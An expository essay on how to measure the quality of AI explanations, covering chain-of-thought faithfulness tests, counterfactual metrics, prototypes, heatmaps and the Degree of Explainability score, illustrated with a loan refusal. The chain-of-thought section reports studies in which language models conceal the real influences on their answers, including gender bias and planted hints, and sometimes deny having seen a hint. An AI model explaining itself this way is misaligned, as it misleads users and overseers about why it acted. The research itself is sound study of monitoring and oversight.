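Most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer ask the model or read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, rather than examine its internals. The model generates both as it generates any other text, by producing likely continuations, and a reason that sounds good is a likely continuation whether or not it influenced the answer.

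In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a couple of good traits. It chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits or skills in 85% of cases and age in 62%, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations still never mentioned gender, and one now cited her age as an advantage.

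Any one of these explanations would have seemed reasonable to an employer. The fault appeared only because somebody applied Woodward's test by changing the gender and asking again.

### The hint test

Miles Turpin and colleagues turned this idea into a systematic test of language models in 2023. They planted something in the prompt that would bias the answer, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a common version:

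1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random and add a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Ask again, and keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The score is the share of cases in which it does.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Zaman and Srivastava count the paper among the main sources of the claim that chains of thought are often unfaithful, although Chen and colleagues also consider chains of thought useful for monitoring models. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases where reasoning models went beyond omitting the hint, writing that they saw no hints in the question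 and then giving the hinted answer.

When Zaman and Srivastava ran the test on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. Nearly all omitted it when it was hidden in formatting or metadata rather than attributed to a professor. The share that omitted it was still high for two larger models, where the lowest was 65%.

Step 3 is meant to guarantee that the hint was a cause, but it is less reliable for yes-or-no questions, which make up one of the three datasets, StrategyQA. If the extra sentence merely disturbs the model and this changes its answer to a yes-or-no question, the new answer is always the hinted one. With four options, the model would often switch to an answer other than the hinted one. A control with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show how often such a disturbance changes the answer.

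*Lie to Me* (2026) applied the test to newer open-weight reasoning models and scored the long "thinking" text the model writes first separately from the answer it then gives the user.

| Model | Thinking text mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
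| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

For the last three models, a developer who reads the thinking text would almost always learn about the hint, but a user who sees only the answer almost never would. Similarly, the bank could record its real reason for refusing Ben in an internal memo and omit it from the letter. A single fidelity score for "the model's explanation" would hide this difference, so researchers have to specify which text they scored.

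The percentages are approximate. According to a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), they come from searching for keywords related to the hint, so a chain of thought that mentions the professor only to dismiss the suggestion would count as acknowledging the hint. The study also finds that the gap depends on the kind of hint. Models tend to be open about deferring to a user's opinion, but less open about following a hint that involves, for example, unethically obtained information.

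### Comparing every concept's effect with its mentions

The hint test tests one planted cause at a time and detects only omissions. It would not detect the fault in Ben's letter, which cites a payment history that made no difference. Matton and colleagues developed a measure that detects both kinds of error, for causes already in the question.

A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as the candidates' ages, and writes versions in which one concept is changed or removed. The researchers then compute two numbers for each concept:

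- Its *causal effect* is how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes. They measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart, and average it over the changed versions.
- Its *explanation-implied effect* is the share of the model's explanations that cite the concept as an influence.

Faithfulness is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between a concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it. It is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects, and negative if they mostly cite those with the smallest effects.

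Ben's letter can serve as a rough example, with the change in his score in place of the divergence. Changing his income, debt and history moves the score by 0.4, 0.3 and 0 respectively, and the letter mentions income and history. The correlation between how much each factor moves the score and whether the letter mentions it is −0.28. If only the decision counts as the output, income is the only factor that changes it, and the correlation is 0.5.

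Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. They collected 50 responses to each version of a question. Brackets show 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
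| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model scored highest on both sets, which surprised the researchers, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is weak evidence. The results for single concepts are more informative. One question describes a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asks which of them is generally incompetent. For GPT-3.5, the men's wealth had an effect of 0.28, compared with 0.37 for what they were doing, yet only 2% of its explanations cited wealth. The correlation used to score the model on this question was still 0.72, because the explanations always cited the most influential concept. A model can therefore score well even when its explanations omit the influence an auditor would most want to know about.

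On the same question, GPT-4o nearly always answered that it couldn't tell, and its explanations cited the ambiguity of the men's actions. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the model often picked the man asking for help, so the ambiguity was evidently not the whole reason. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity.

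The medical questions also produced false inclusions. In a question about a patient who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and never cited her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect, 0.32.

Like the deletion test, the method has trouble with concepts that are correlated, as Matton and colleagues acknowledge.

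### What an omission or a mention leaves undecided

A chain of thought that leaves out a cause may be false or only incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test doesn't distinguish the two, since a few sentences can't report everything that influenced a large network. An unmentioned hint may also have been a minor influence. If a model was almost evenly split between two answers, even a weak influence was enough to change its answer, and the considerations it did mention may have contributed more than the hint did.

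They offer several kinds of evidence. One is that some chains of thought that never mention the hint still affect the answer. Replacing such a chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting.

They also measured the hint's direct and indirect effects separately. For the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the chain of thought written without it. For the indirect effect, they kept the original question and inserted the chain of thought written with the hint present. With the professor hint, the inserted text alone significantly raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three small models, so the chain of thought influenced the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards.

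This is good evidence that the text causally affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the text is true. A chain of thought that argues speciously for the professor's answer would also raise the probability of that answer, without telling the reader where the answer came from.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models often mention the hint if they get more attempts. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model, but below 50% for the other two. With the hidden hints, more attempts hardly raised this chance for the small models. The pattern suggests that only some omissions result from compression. But a user normally reads one chain of thought, and Ben gets one letter, so the low rate for a single attempt is the relevant figure for them.

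Like an omission, a mention of the hint is inconclusive. A model may work out an answer on its own and then note at the end that the professor agrees. The hint test would count this as faithful if the answer had switched, even if the hint affected the answer in a different way from the one described.

Deciding what counts as a mention is also difficult. Zaman and Srivastava used another language model as the judge. Its labels matched their own annotations 80% of the time, but mentions are rare. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it detected only 31% of the real ones. Their main conclusions held when they repeated the comparisons using only texts that contained no words from the hint, but the exact rates of omission are less reliable.

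Looking inside the model could settle some of these cases. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that never mention the professor and translated the internal states of Llama-3.2-3B into the words they most resembled. At some positions they found words from the hint, most strongly between layers 20 and 25. They had selected positions where such words appeared, so this doesn't show how common the traces are. It also doesn't show that the model used them. Researchers could test that with an interchange intervention, copying in the state at those layers from a run without the hint and checking whether the model returns to its original answer.

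## Contrastive measures: why this outcome rather than that one

A full causal account of Ben's score must include his low debt, which contributed 0.3. But his low debt doesn't explain why the bank refused him rather than approving him, because it counted in his favour. This kind of contrast is essential to Bas van Fraassen's theory of explanation in *The Scientific Image* (1980).

### Van Fraassen's theory

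For van Fraassen, an explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than the alternatives?" People can use the same words to ask about different alternatives. Someone who asks why the bank refused Ben a loan may mean "rather than approving him" or "rather than asking him for a guarantor". Ben's finances explain why the bank didn't approve him, but only the bank's policy explains why it didn't ask for a guarantor.

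A relation of relevance determines which facts can serve as an answer. An auditor might accept anything in the bank's formula, while Ben might accept only something he can change. A good answer favours P, meaning that, given the background beliefs of the people involved, it makes P more probable compared with the alternatives.

Suppose someone knows which of the eight possible applicants the bank refuses, considers all eight equally likely, and knows nothing about Ben. The probability that the bank refuses Ben is then 0.5 for this person. Learning that Ben has no stable income raises it to 1. Learning instead that he has a flawed payment history leaves it at 0.5, because the bank approves two of the four applicants with a flawed history. The second reason in the bank's letter therefore does not favour refusal.

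The explanation could succeed if Ben had other background beliefs. If he thinks the bank turns down most people with a flawed history, hearing about his own will make the refusal seem more likely to him. The relevance relation is just as flexible. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no limits on it, so even the positions of the planets could count as explaining an event.

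A counterfactual explanation avoids much of this trouble because it relies on the model. "With a stable income, you would have got the loan" is true or false whatever Ben believes, and the bank can check it by running the formula again. But this brings counterfactuals close to Woodward's causal theory, in which a cause is something that would change the outcome if somebody changed it. Sovrano and colleagues class measures of counterfactuals under van Fraassen's theory, including three from *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021). That paper cites Woodward and David Lewis for the philosophical importance of counterfactuals. It lists van Fraassen's book in the bibliography but never cites it in the text.

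### Measures of counterfactual explanations

The table gives a common or simple version of each measure.

| Measure | How to compute it | Good value |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | (counterfactuals that get the desired outcome) / (counterfactuals offered) | High |
| Proximity | Sum over all features of (size of the change) / (range of the feature) | Low |
| Sparsity | Number of features changed | Low |
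| Coverage | (cases with an acceptable counterfactual) / (all cases) | High |
| Diversity | Average distance between the counterfactuals offered for one input | High |
| Actionability | (counterfactuals that change only what the person can change) / (counterfactuals offered) | High |

Papers define these measures differently. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) negates the distance and defines sparsity so that it rises as fewer features change, so higher values are better for both. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) computes diversity within a single counterfactual. This score is high when the changed features are only weakly related statistically, which is different from offering someone a choice of counterfactuals.

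Coverage depends on which counterfactuals count as acceptable. Keane and an earlier co-author accepted any counterfactual with at most two changes, and looked for counterfactuals among the cases already in the data. Suppose the bank's files contain only Anna, Ben and Carla, who has a clean history and nothing else. The bank approved Anna and refused the other two, and Anna differs from each of them in two features. Coverage is then 1 with a limit of two changes and 0 with a limit of one.

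Proximity and sparsity can also conflict. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes methods that minimise the number of changed features from methods that minimise the total distance. For example, an applicant might get a loan either by raising her income by 40% of its range, or by raising her income and reducing the amount she requests, each by 10% of its range. The first option is sparser because it changes only one feature, but the second is closer, with a total distance of 0.2 rather than 0.4.

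### Short answers that Ben cannot use

Ben scores 0.4 and needs 0.5. Because his features are all yes-or-no, proximity and sparsity give the same number.

| What changes for Ben | New score | Decision | Sparsity and proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| He gets a stable income | 0.8 | Approved | 1 |
| He gets a clean history | 0.4 | Refused | 1 |
| He gets both | 0.8 | Approved | 2 |
| He gets a stable income and runs up debts | 0.5 | Approved | 2 |

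Changing the applicant's history to a clean one scores as well on proximity and sparsity as changing his income to a stable one, although it wouldn't get him the loan. Only validity, of the six measures, requires running the model, so the others mean little without it.

The last row is valid but silly advice. A method designed to produce diverse counterfactuals might still include it because it differs from the alternatives. Diversity also wouldn't give Ben much choice, since every valid counterfactual includes a stable income.

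Suppose Ben looks after his mother and can't take a steady job. A stable income is still the closest and sparsest valid counterfactual, but he can't act on it, and proximity and sparsity don't measure whether he can. None of the other valid counterfactuals is actionable for him either, and a bank that reported only proximity would not discover this.

Now suppose the bank also approves applicants with low debt who bring a guarantor and open a savings account. Ben could do both within a week. The stable income would still score better on proximity and sparsity, because it is one change and the new option takes two. The two changes are a minimal set, meaning that nothing can be left out, because neither the guarantor nor the account is enough alone. A method that looks for minimal sets could therefore offer Ben the new option, but one that looks for the smallest number of changes could not.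 *Axiomatic Foundations* describes both kinds of method as promoting sparsity.

A partial remedy is to multiply each change by a weight for how hard it is to make. If the weight is 5 for a stable income and 1 for everything else, the income route has a total of 5 and the guarantor route a total of 2. But somebody has to choose the weights, and they would be different for an applicant who has just received a job offer.

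Keane and colleagues propose standard measures of proximity, sparsity and coverage, but not of actionability, because researchers would first have to agree on which features a person can change in every dataset. Dembinsky and colleagues found 25 publications with measures of how small a change is, but only 7 with measures of actionability.

### Whether people prefer close and sparse counterfactuals

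Researchers often justify proximity and sparsity by saying that people find small changes easier to understand. Keane and colleagues surveyed 100 methods for producing counterfactuals and found little evidence for this. They describe five deficits in how researchers evaluate the methods:

| Deficit | What the survey found |
|---|---|
| Few tests with users | 25 of the 100 methods had a user study, and 7 had one that compared methods |
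| Plausibility defined by intuition | Researchers equate it with closeness, with changing the "right" features, or with resembling the data |
| No agreed level of sparsity | Where papers commit to a number of changes, it ranges from 1 or 2 up to between 8 and 30 |
| Coverage seldom reported | 22% reported it, with differing definitions |
| Few comparisons between methods | 40 of the 100 made any, and some compared only variants of their own method |

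The abstract gives the share of methods tested on users as 21%, but this seems to be the share of papers in the survey (25 of 117). The share of methods is 25%. The figures are from early 2021, when the field was growing fast.

Keane and colleagues knew of only one group at the time that had directly tested how many changes people prefer in a counterfactual. Maximilian Förster and colleagues at the University of Ulm found that people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much higher than those with one. If that holds generally, minimising the number of changes makes explanations worse.

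In a pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) gave 20 people 20 refused loan applications, each with two counterfactuals, and asked which one was more acceptable to act on. One was closer by the ordinary measure, and the other was closer when the researchers weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. People chose the ordinarily closer one in about 64% of cases, and the sparser one, which changed fewer features, in about 69%.

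Choudhury and colleagues conclude that proximity and sparsity don't capture what users want. Both measures still beat the 50% expected from guessing, and ordinary proximity might do better on typical pairs, because the study used only pairs on which the two versions of proximity disagreed. Proximity with the researchers' own weights did worse, at 36%. One participant would rather move from a private employer to the government than ask for a smaller loan, though the researchers had weighted the smaller loan as the easier change.

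Participants also ranked the difficulty of the changes very differently, and often rejected a counterfactual because one change was too large. Choudhury and colleagues therefore built a two-stage model that first rules out any counterfactual exceeding a person's limit for some feature, then picks the closest of the rest, using weights learned from that person's choices. In a study with 41 participants, the model predicted the preferred counterfactual 84% of the time. This result supports using personal weights, but the bank would have to question Ben at some length to learn his.

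These results don't necessarily contradict Förster's. A person may find an explanation with three changes more informative and still prefer to have only one thing to do.

Liedeker and colleagues tested seven computed measures, including proximity and sparsity, against people's ratings of counterfactuals. They showed 167 people a selection from 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and asked them to rate whether each was, for example, understandable, plausible and satisfying. The measures generally correlated weakly with the average ratings, and the correlations varied between the three datasets. Combining more measures did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings.

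This is evidence against using the measures as substitutes for human judgement, but the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. The counterfactuals were also very similar in quality. All were valid and came from one method, which already aims for closeness and plausibility. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.22, so there was little variation for any measure to predict. One of the five questions was also about the accuracy of the model's prediction rather than the explanation.

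### Winning on one's own measure

Many methods find a counterfactual by minimising a sum of penalties. For example, *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) includes penalties for the share of features changed and for distance from the original input. If a researcher compares such a method with rivals by counting changed features, it has an advantage because it is designed to keep that number low. The comparison shows how well the method limits changes, but not whether anyone is better off with fewer of them.

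In Ben's case, a method that minimises the number of changes would return the stable income, while one that minimises effort would return the guarantor and the savings account. Each method scores best on the quantity it minimises, so the bank can't use these results to decide which quantity it should care about.

The choice of distance can determine which explanation scores best. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations* uses cosine distance as its distance penalty, which compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their magnitude. If an applicant's rescaled features were all numerical and all doubled, the cosine distance would be 0, but the ordinary measure of proximity would count every change.

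Judging a method by the same quantity it optimizes is harmless when that quantity is clearly worth having. Validity is one example, because an invalid counterfactual is a false statement about the model. Proximity is at best a stand-in for something else, such as ease of understanding, and a method that optimizes heavily for proximity may no longer achieve that other goal.

Keane and colleagues reproduce an example with recordings of brain activity. A real recording with the other classification was 38.29 from the original, and an artificial one, generated by a method that minimises distance, was 3.88 from it. But the artificial recording contained a spike that made it unlike the real data. Keane and colleagues doubt that users would find either recording plausible. Yet they also propose a *relative distance* measure, which divides the distance of generated counterfactuals by that of real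 ones. The measure assumes that closer is better, which they say needs testing. The artificial recording would score about 0.1, which is excellent on this measure.

They mention the circularity in a footnote and set it aside. Their main remedy, testing the measures on people, would address it, because a method's designers can't guarantee a good result with users by choosing a penalty.

### Prototypes

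A *prototype* is a typical example that shows how a model treats a class of inputs. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose two measures for a set of N examples that explains an output y*:

non-representativeness = (sum of ℓ(y*, f(e)) over the examples e) / N

diversity = (sum of the distances between examples, over all ordered pairs) / 2N

As before, f is the model and ℓ a measure of error. Low non-representativeness means the model's outputs for the examples are close to y*. High diversity means the examples are unlike each other, but diversity also grows with the size of the set. If all the examples are equally far apart, going from three to six multiplies diversity by 2.5, so it is a fair comparison only between sets of the same size.

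They tried the measures on a network that recognises rotated handwritten digits, using three methods that each chose six prototypes per digit:

| Measure | ProtoDash | MMD | K-medoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity (high is good) | 11.01 | 9.59 | 8.81 |
| Non-representativeness (low is good) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The rankings are exactly opposite. The K-medoids prototypes for the digit 4 all suggest that a 4 has an open top and a fairly thin stroke, but the other methods show that the network also recognises 4s with a closed top. The ProtoDash prototypes are less faithful, but they hint that the network may mistake a 7 for a 2, which is useful to someone looking for faults.

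Sovrano and colleagues also class these measures as contrastive, but that description fits non-representativeness poorly. If the bank explains Ben's refusal by pointing to Carla, whom it also refused, the error is 0. If it points to someone like Ben but with a stable income, whom it approved, the error is as large as it can be, even though this example shows why the bank refused Ben rather than approving him. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez intend their measures for counterfactual examples as well as prototypes, but for counterfactuals, y* would have to be the desired outcome instead of the actual one.

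### Heatmaps without a contrast

Sovrano and Vitali also put two measures for heatmaps under van Fraassen's theory. The measures come from Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. A network looks at an artificial picture of coloured shapes and answers a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Because a computer drew the picture, Arras and colleagues know exactly which pixels belong to the sphere. These pixels form a mask, and a good heatmap should put most of its relevance (the attributions of the pixels) inside it:

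relevance mass accuracy = (relevance inside the mask) / (relevance in the whole picture)

relevance rank accuracy = (pixels inside the mask among the K most relevant) / K

K is the number of pixels in the mask. Suppose the sphere covers two pixels, with relevances of 5 and 1, one pixel elsewhere has a relevance of 2, and the rest have none. The mass accuracy is 6/8, or 0.75. The two most relevant pixels are those with relevances of 5 and 2, and only the first is on the sphere, so the rank accuracy is 0.5.

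The measures are valid only if the network bases its answer on the object in question. Arras and colleagues have fairly good grounds for assuming that it does, because the background is uninformative by design and the network answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. They also repeated the test with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself, and the scores of the best methods rose by no more than 0.02.

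On these measures, guided backpropagation did very well and Grad-CAM was among the worst, the reverse of their results when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. But Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same measures they used to compare the methods, and reported the best scores without a separate test set. The settings mattered a great deal. Integrated gradients scored only 0.27 on both measures with the black baseline image its inventors used, and much better with a grey one. People who use these methods on ordinary photographs have no mask to tune on, so they will probably get worse results. The comparison is somewhat more reliable for the harder questions, where Arras and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen on the simple ones.

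These measures are not contrastive, because no alternative answer enters the calculation. The heatmap explains the network's score for the answer it gave, say "metal", and the mask depends only on the question about the sphere. Van Fraassen's question would be why the network answered "metal" rather than "rubber". The measures may seem contrastive because the network receives a question, but that question is about the picture.

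A heatmap could show why a model answered "metal" rather than "rubber" by attributing the difference between the two scores to the pixels. It might highlight a reflection on the sphere, while a heatmap for "metal" alone might highlight the sphere's outline. Relevance mass accuracy would be 1 for both, since all the relevance is on the sphere.

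## Measures of how many questions an explanation can answer

Ben may have questions that involve no contrast and don't start with "why", such as what counts as a stable income, how the bank arrives at a score, or when he can apply again. In Peter Achinstein's 1983 theory, an answer to any of these questions explains something if the speaker gives it to make Ben understand.

Suppose a clerk tells Ben that his score was below the threshold, but only because the bank makes her read that sentence to everyone it refuses. She has answered his question without explaining anything. A colleague who said the same sentence to help Ben understand would be explaining, but nobody could tell the difference from a transcript.

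In Sovrano and Vitali's summary of the theory, the answer must also be correct, and it can't just fill in the blank in a ready-made sentence. They think most software that gives every user the same explanation does little more than fill in blanks.

Sovrano and Vitali consider an apparent counterexample to the idea that explanations answer questions. A professor opens a course with an overview that the students know too little to have asked for. The overview explains something to them, although it seems to answer no question. Sovrano and Vitali reply that it answers basic questions the students would otherwise have had to ask, such as why, how, what for and when.

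These basic questions replace intention in this version of the theory, since people who want to be understood usually anticipate what the listener will ask next. In one example, a person is asked "How are you doing?" Replying "I am good" only answers the question, while replying that she is happy because a good venue has just accepted her paper also explains, because it says why.

The number of questions an explanation answers doesn't always show whether the speaker intends to be understood. A salesman may answer a dozen questions nobody asked in order to hide the one fact that matters, while a doctor who knows her patient well may need only one sentence to make herself understood.

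### Computing the Degree of Explainability

To compute the Degree of Explainability (DoX), Sovrano and Vitali need a text and a list of *aspects*, the topics that it ought to explain. For Ben's refusal, these might be income, debt, payment history and the approval threshold. A program then takes these steps:

1. It splits the text into small clauses. "We refused the loan because you have no stable income" contains the clauses "we refused the loan" and "you have no stable income".
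2. It finds the clauses that concern each aspect.
3. It combines every aspect with every question type, which gives questions such as "What is debt?" and "Why debt?"
4. A neural network converts each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for each clause together with the sentence around it. The network has learned to give questions and their correct answers similar embeddings. The similarity, p, therefore serves as an estimate of how well the clause answers the question.
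5. The program drops every p below 0.15. It also drops any clause that answers a question in nearly the same way as a higher-scoring clause.
6. It adds up what remains for each aspect and question type, averages over the aspects, and then averages over the question types.

In symbols, for an aspect a and a question type q:

P(a, q) = sum of p over the remaining clauses about a

R(q) = (sum of P(a, q) over all aspects) / (number of aspects)

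average DoX = (sum of R(q) over all question types) / (number of question types)

The question types come from linguistics. Eight are single words (what, who, how, where, when, which, whose and why), and seventeen are more specific, such as "despite what" and "what is an example". Sovrano and Vitali found the threshold of 0.15 by trial on the two systems they later used in their experiments.

For example, the sentence "angina happens when some part of your heart does not get enough oxygen" has an average DoX of 0.29 when the aspects are heart, stroke, vessel, disease, angina and symptom. "What effect" gets the highest score, 0.59, followed by "why", "how" and "in what case" with 0.57 each, while "who" and "when" get 0. These scores seem sensible, because the sentence gives a cause and mentions no person, and its "when" introduces a condition rather than a time. A sentence about a researcher's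 pleasure at having a paper accepted scores 0 for the same aspects.

But a sentence claiming that angina happens when the heart gets too much oxygen would probably score about as well, since it has the same topics and form. Because DoX assumes the text is true, it leaves out Achinstein's requirement that the answer be correct, as well as his requirement of intention.

### What the sum rewards

Suppose the only aspects are income and debt, the only question type is "why", and the text has one clause about income with a p of 0.6. The DoX score is (0.6 + 0)/2, or 0.3. Adding a clause about debt with the same p raises the score to 0.6. Adding a second, different clause about income instead has the same effect, even though the text still contains nothing about debt. DoX therefore adds up the relevant material in a text rather than counting the questions the text can answer.

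Sovrano and Vitali defend the sum by arguing that a mean over clauses would make it pointless to compare a short text with a long one. They are right that a mean would be worse, because adding a useful but slightly less relevant sentence would lower it. They also concede that a sum has no maximum, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself. Another option is to measure the share of questions for which the text has at least one good answer. This share would lie between 0 and 1 and favour the clause about debt, but it would give no credit for extra detail.

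*Understanding Understanding* (2024), a separate proposal about whether machines can understand, counts an agent as understanding a domain if its answers to questions about the domain score above some pass mark, such as 0.7, on average. Since nobody can ask every question, an examiner asks a random sample. According to the paper, an explanation also effectively answers many similar questions that nobody asked.

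The bank's formula, written as one sentence, gives the decision for all eight possible applicants and shows what would happen if any applicant's details changed. A list of the eight decisions contains more clauses, so it could easily get a higher DoX, unless the program discarded most of those clauses as duplicates. Yet anyone with the formula could write the list, and the list doesn't show how the bank calculates its decisions.

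### Pages with and without an explanation

In their first experiment, Sovrano and Vitali scored web pages from two systems. One is IBM's demonstration credit approval system, in which a neural network decides whether to approve a loan and an explanation method called CEM lists the factors that would have to change for a different decision. The other predicts heart disease so that help desk staff can decide whether a caller should speak to a doctor. Its explanation method, TreeSHAP, shows how much each of the patient's measurements contributed to the prediction. The table gives the average DoX of each page with and without the explanation, for two embedding networks.

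| System | Embedding network | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | MiniLM | 0.46 | 1.52 |
| Credit approval | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| Heart disease | MiniLM | 0.53 | 1.49 |
| Heart disease | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.27 | 0.84 |

The scores were almost certain to rise, because the aspects for the credit system included the relative importance of the factors in changing the result, which is what CEM reports. Sovrano and Vitali counted 43% of the aspects as covered by the credit page without the explanation and 100% with it. They admit that comparing a system with an unexplained version of itself is a naive test.

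For the credit page with its explanation, MiniLM's scores for single question types were 1.53 for "why", 1.51 for "when", 1.46 for "where" and 1.41 for "whose". A page about why an application failed is unlikely to answer "where" questions almost as well as "why" questions. The other network scored "why" (0.64) below "where" (0.73) and "when" (0.87). The similarity score seems to depend mainly on whether a clause is on the right topic, and much less on whether it answers the question. The program could distinguish question types in the angina sentence, but it barely did so in these longer texts.

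### The quiz studies

The second experiment uses two earlier studies in which people read about one of the systems and took a multiple-choice quiz. Some participants saw only the plain page, which included the output of CEM or TreeSHAP. Others used versions that also drew on dozens of web pages about credit or heart disease. Sovrano and Vitali took the aspects for DoX from the quiz questions.

| | Credit approval | Heart disease |
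|---|---|---|
| Participants | 103 | 89 |
| Extra web pages | 58 | 103 |
| Quiz questions | 7 | 18 |
| Questions the plain page could answer | 2 | 3 |
| Average DoX of the plain page (MiniLM) | 1.19 | 0.21 |
| Average DoX with the extra pages (MiniLM) | 18.75 | 21.59 |

For credit, the richer version let users click on a word to open an overview of it. For heart disease, there were three: a static document of more than 50 printed pages, a version with overviews that answered only "how" and "why" questions, and YAI4Hu, which had fuller overviews and a search box.

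Participants with a richer version did significantly better on the questions that the plain page could not answer (p = 0.007 for credit, and between 0.0002 and 0.02 for the three heart disease versions). In their first report of the credit study, Sovrano and Vitali also give a p-value of 0.036 for effectiveness, apparently over the whole quiz. They conclude that DoX can serve as a proxy for explainability, and that their experiments "clearly and undoubtedly" confirm the hypothesis behind it.

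That claim is too strong, because people who can look up an answer will usually do better than people who can't, and a word count would have predicted the same result. One quiz question was "What is LDL?" (a type of cholesterol). The plain page didn't explain the term, so its readers had to know the answer already or guess. Sovrano and Vitali estimate that the plain pages had about a hundredth of the information in the other versions. With the extra pages, DoX was about 16 times as high for credit and about 100 times as high for heart disease.

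Each study also compares only two values of DoX. Such a comparison can't show that a moderate increase helps, or that DoX predicts quiz results better than text length does. A stricter test would use texts of equal length that answer different numbers of the quiz questions.

The three richer heart disease versions have the same score, 21.59, because they use the same material, but they weren't equally useful. According to Sovrano and Vitali's own analysis, users couldn't find out which tests measure bad cholesterol from the version limited to "how" and "why", but could from the other two. They argue that separating content from presentation is an advantage, because an evaluator can discover without paying participants that the material can't answer people's questions, a problem no interface can fix. They recommend DoX as a cheaper check during development and accept that it can't fully replace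 user studies.

This is a reasonable use for a measure of content, but content can score highly without being what the reader needs. If the bank attached 50 pages from a consumer website to Ben's letter, and those pages discussed income and debt at length, the DoX would rise sharply even if they didn't include the reason the bank refused him.

Sovrano and Vitali call DoX objective because the program always gives the same score for the same text and aspects. But someone has to choose the aspects. The plain heart disease page scored 1.49 with the aspects from the first experiment and 0.21 with those from the quiz. Weighting all question types equally is also a choice, and in Ben's case it would make "whose" as important as "why". Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that people seem to care most about "why", but see equal weights as probably the only objective solution.

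### Legal documents

Sovrano and Vitali hoped that DoX could help check whether companies give the explanations that the law requires, though they had no way to decide what score would be enough. *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (Sovrano, Lognoul and Bacchelli, 2023) tried it on a European Union rule requiring online platforms to explain how they rank sellers or websites. Three legal experts rated the documentation of six platforms, including Amazon and Google, against a checklist. For each checklist question, an automated tool then searched the documentation for relevant paragraphs, used GPT-4 to write a yes-or-no answer from them, and computed the DoX of the answer.

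The tool agreed with the majority of the experts on 63.89% of the 108 questions, the same rate as ChatGPT 3.5 without DoX. Random answers agreed on 54.63%, and always answering "yes" on 39.81%. Always answering "no" would therefore have agreed on 60.19%, only four questions fewer than the tool.

This comparison doesn't test DoX, since it uses only GPT-4's yes or no answers. The researchers also compared the experts' verdicts with three scores: DoX, the relevance of the best paragraph, and the product of the two. All three were significantly higher where the experts had said yes, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.54 in absolute value, and the product did best. DoX therefore gives some information about the experts' judgments, but the simple relevance score did nearly as well.

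Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying software compliance*, applied the same tool to the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. They turned the requirements into 65 questions and drafted documents for a credit approval system and a system that estimates medical costs. The tool's scores had a moderate, statistically significant correlation with the judgements of three legal experts. Sovrano is the first author of both studies, and one of the expert raters in each was also an author, so an independent test would be more convincing.

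Their own example shows why the assumption of truth matters. A developer who is asked how a system reduces bias could reply, "We use a bias-correction algorithm." DoX would give a higher score to a reply that the algorithm compares the training data with several diverse datasets and so keeps predictions fair across groups, but a company could write this second reply whether or not its algorithm did any of this.

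### Using the questions to write explanations

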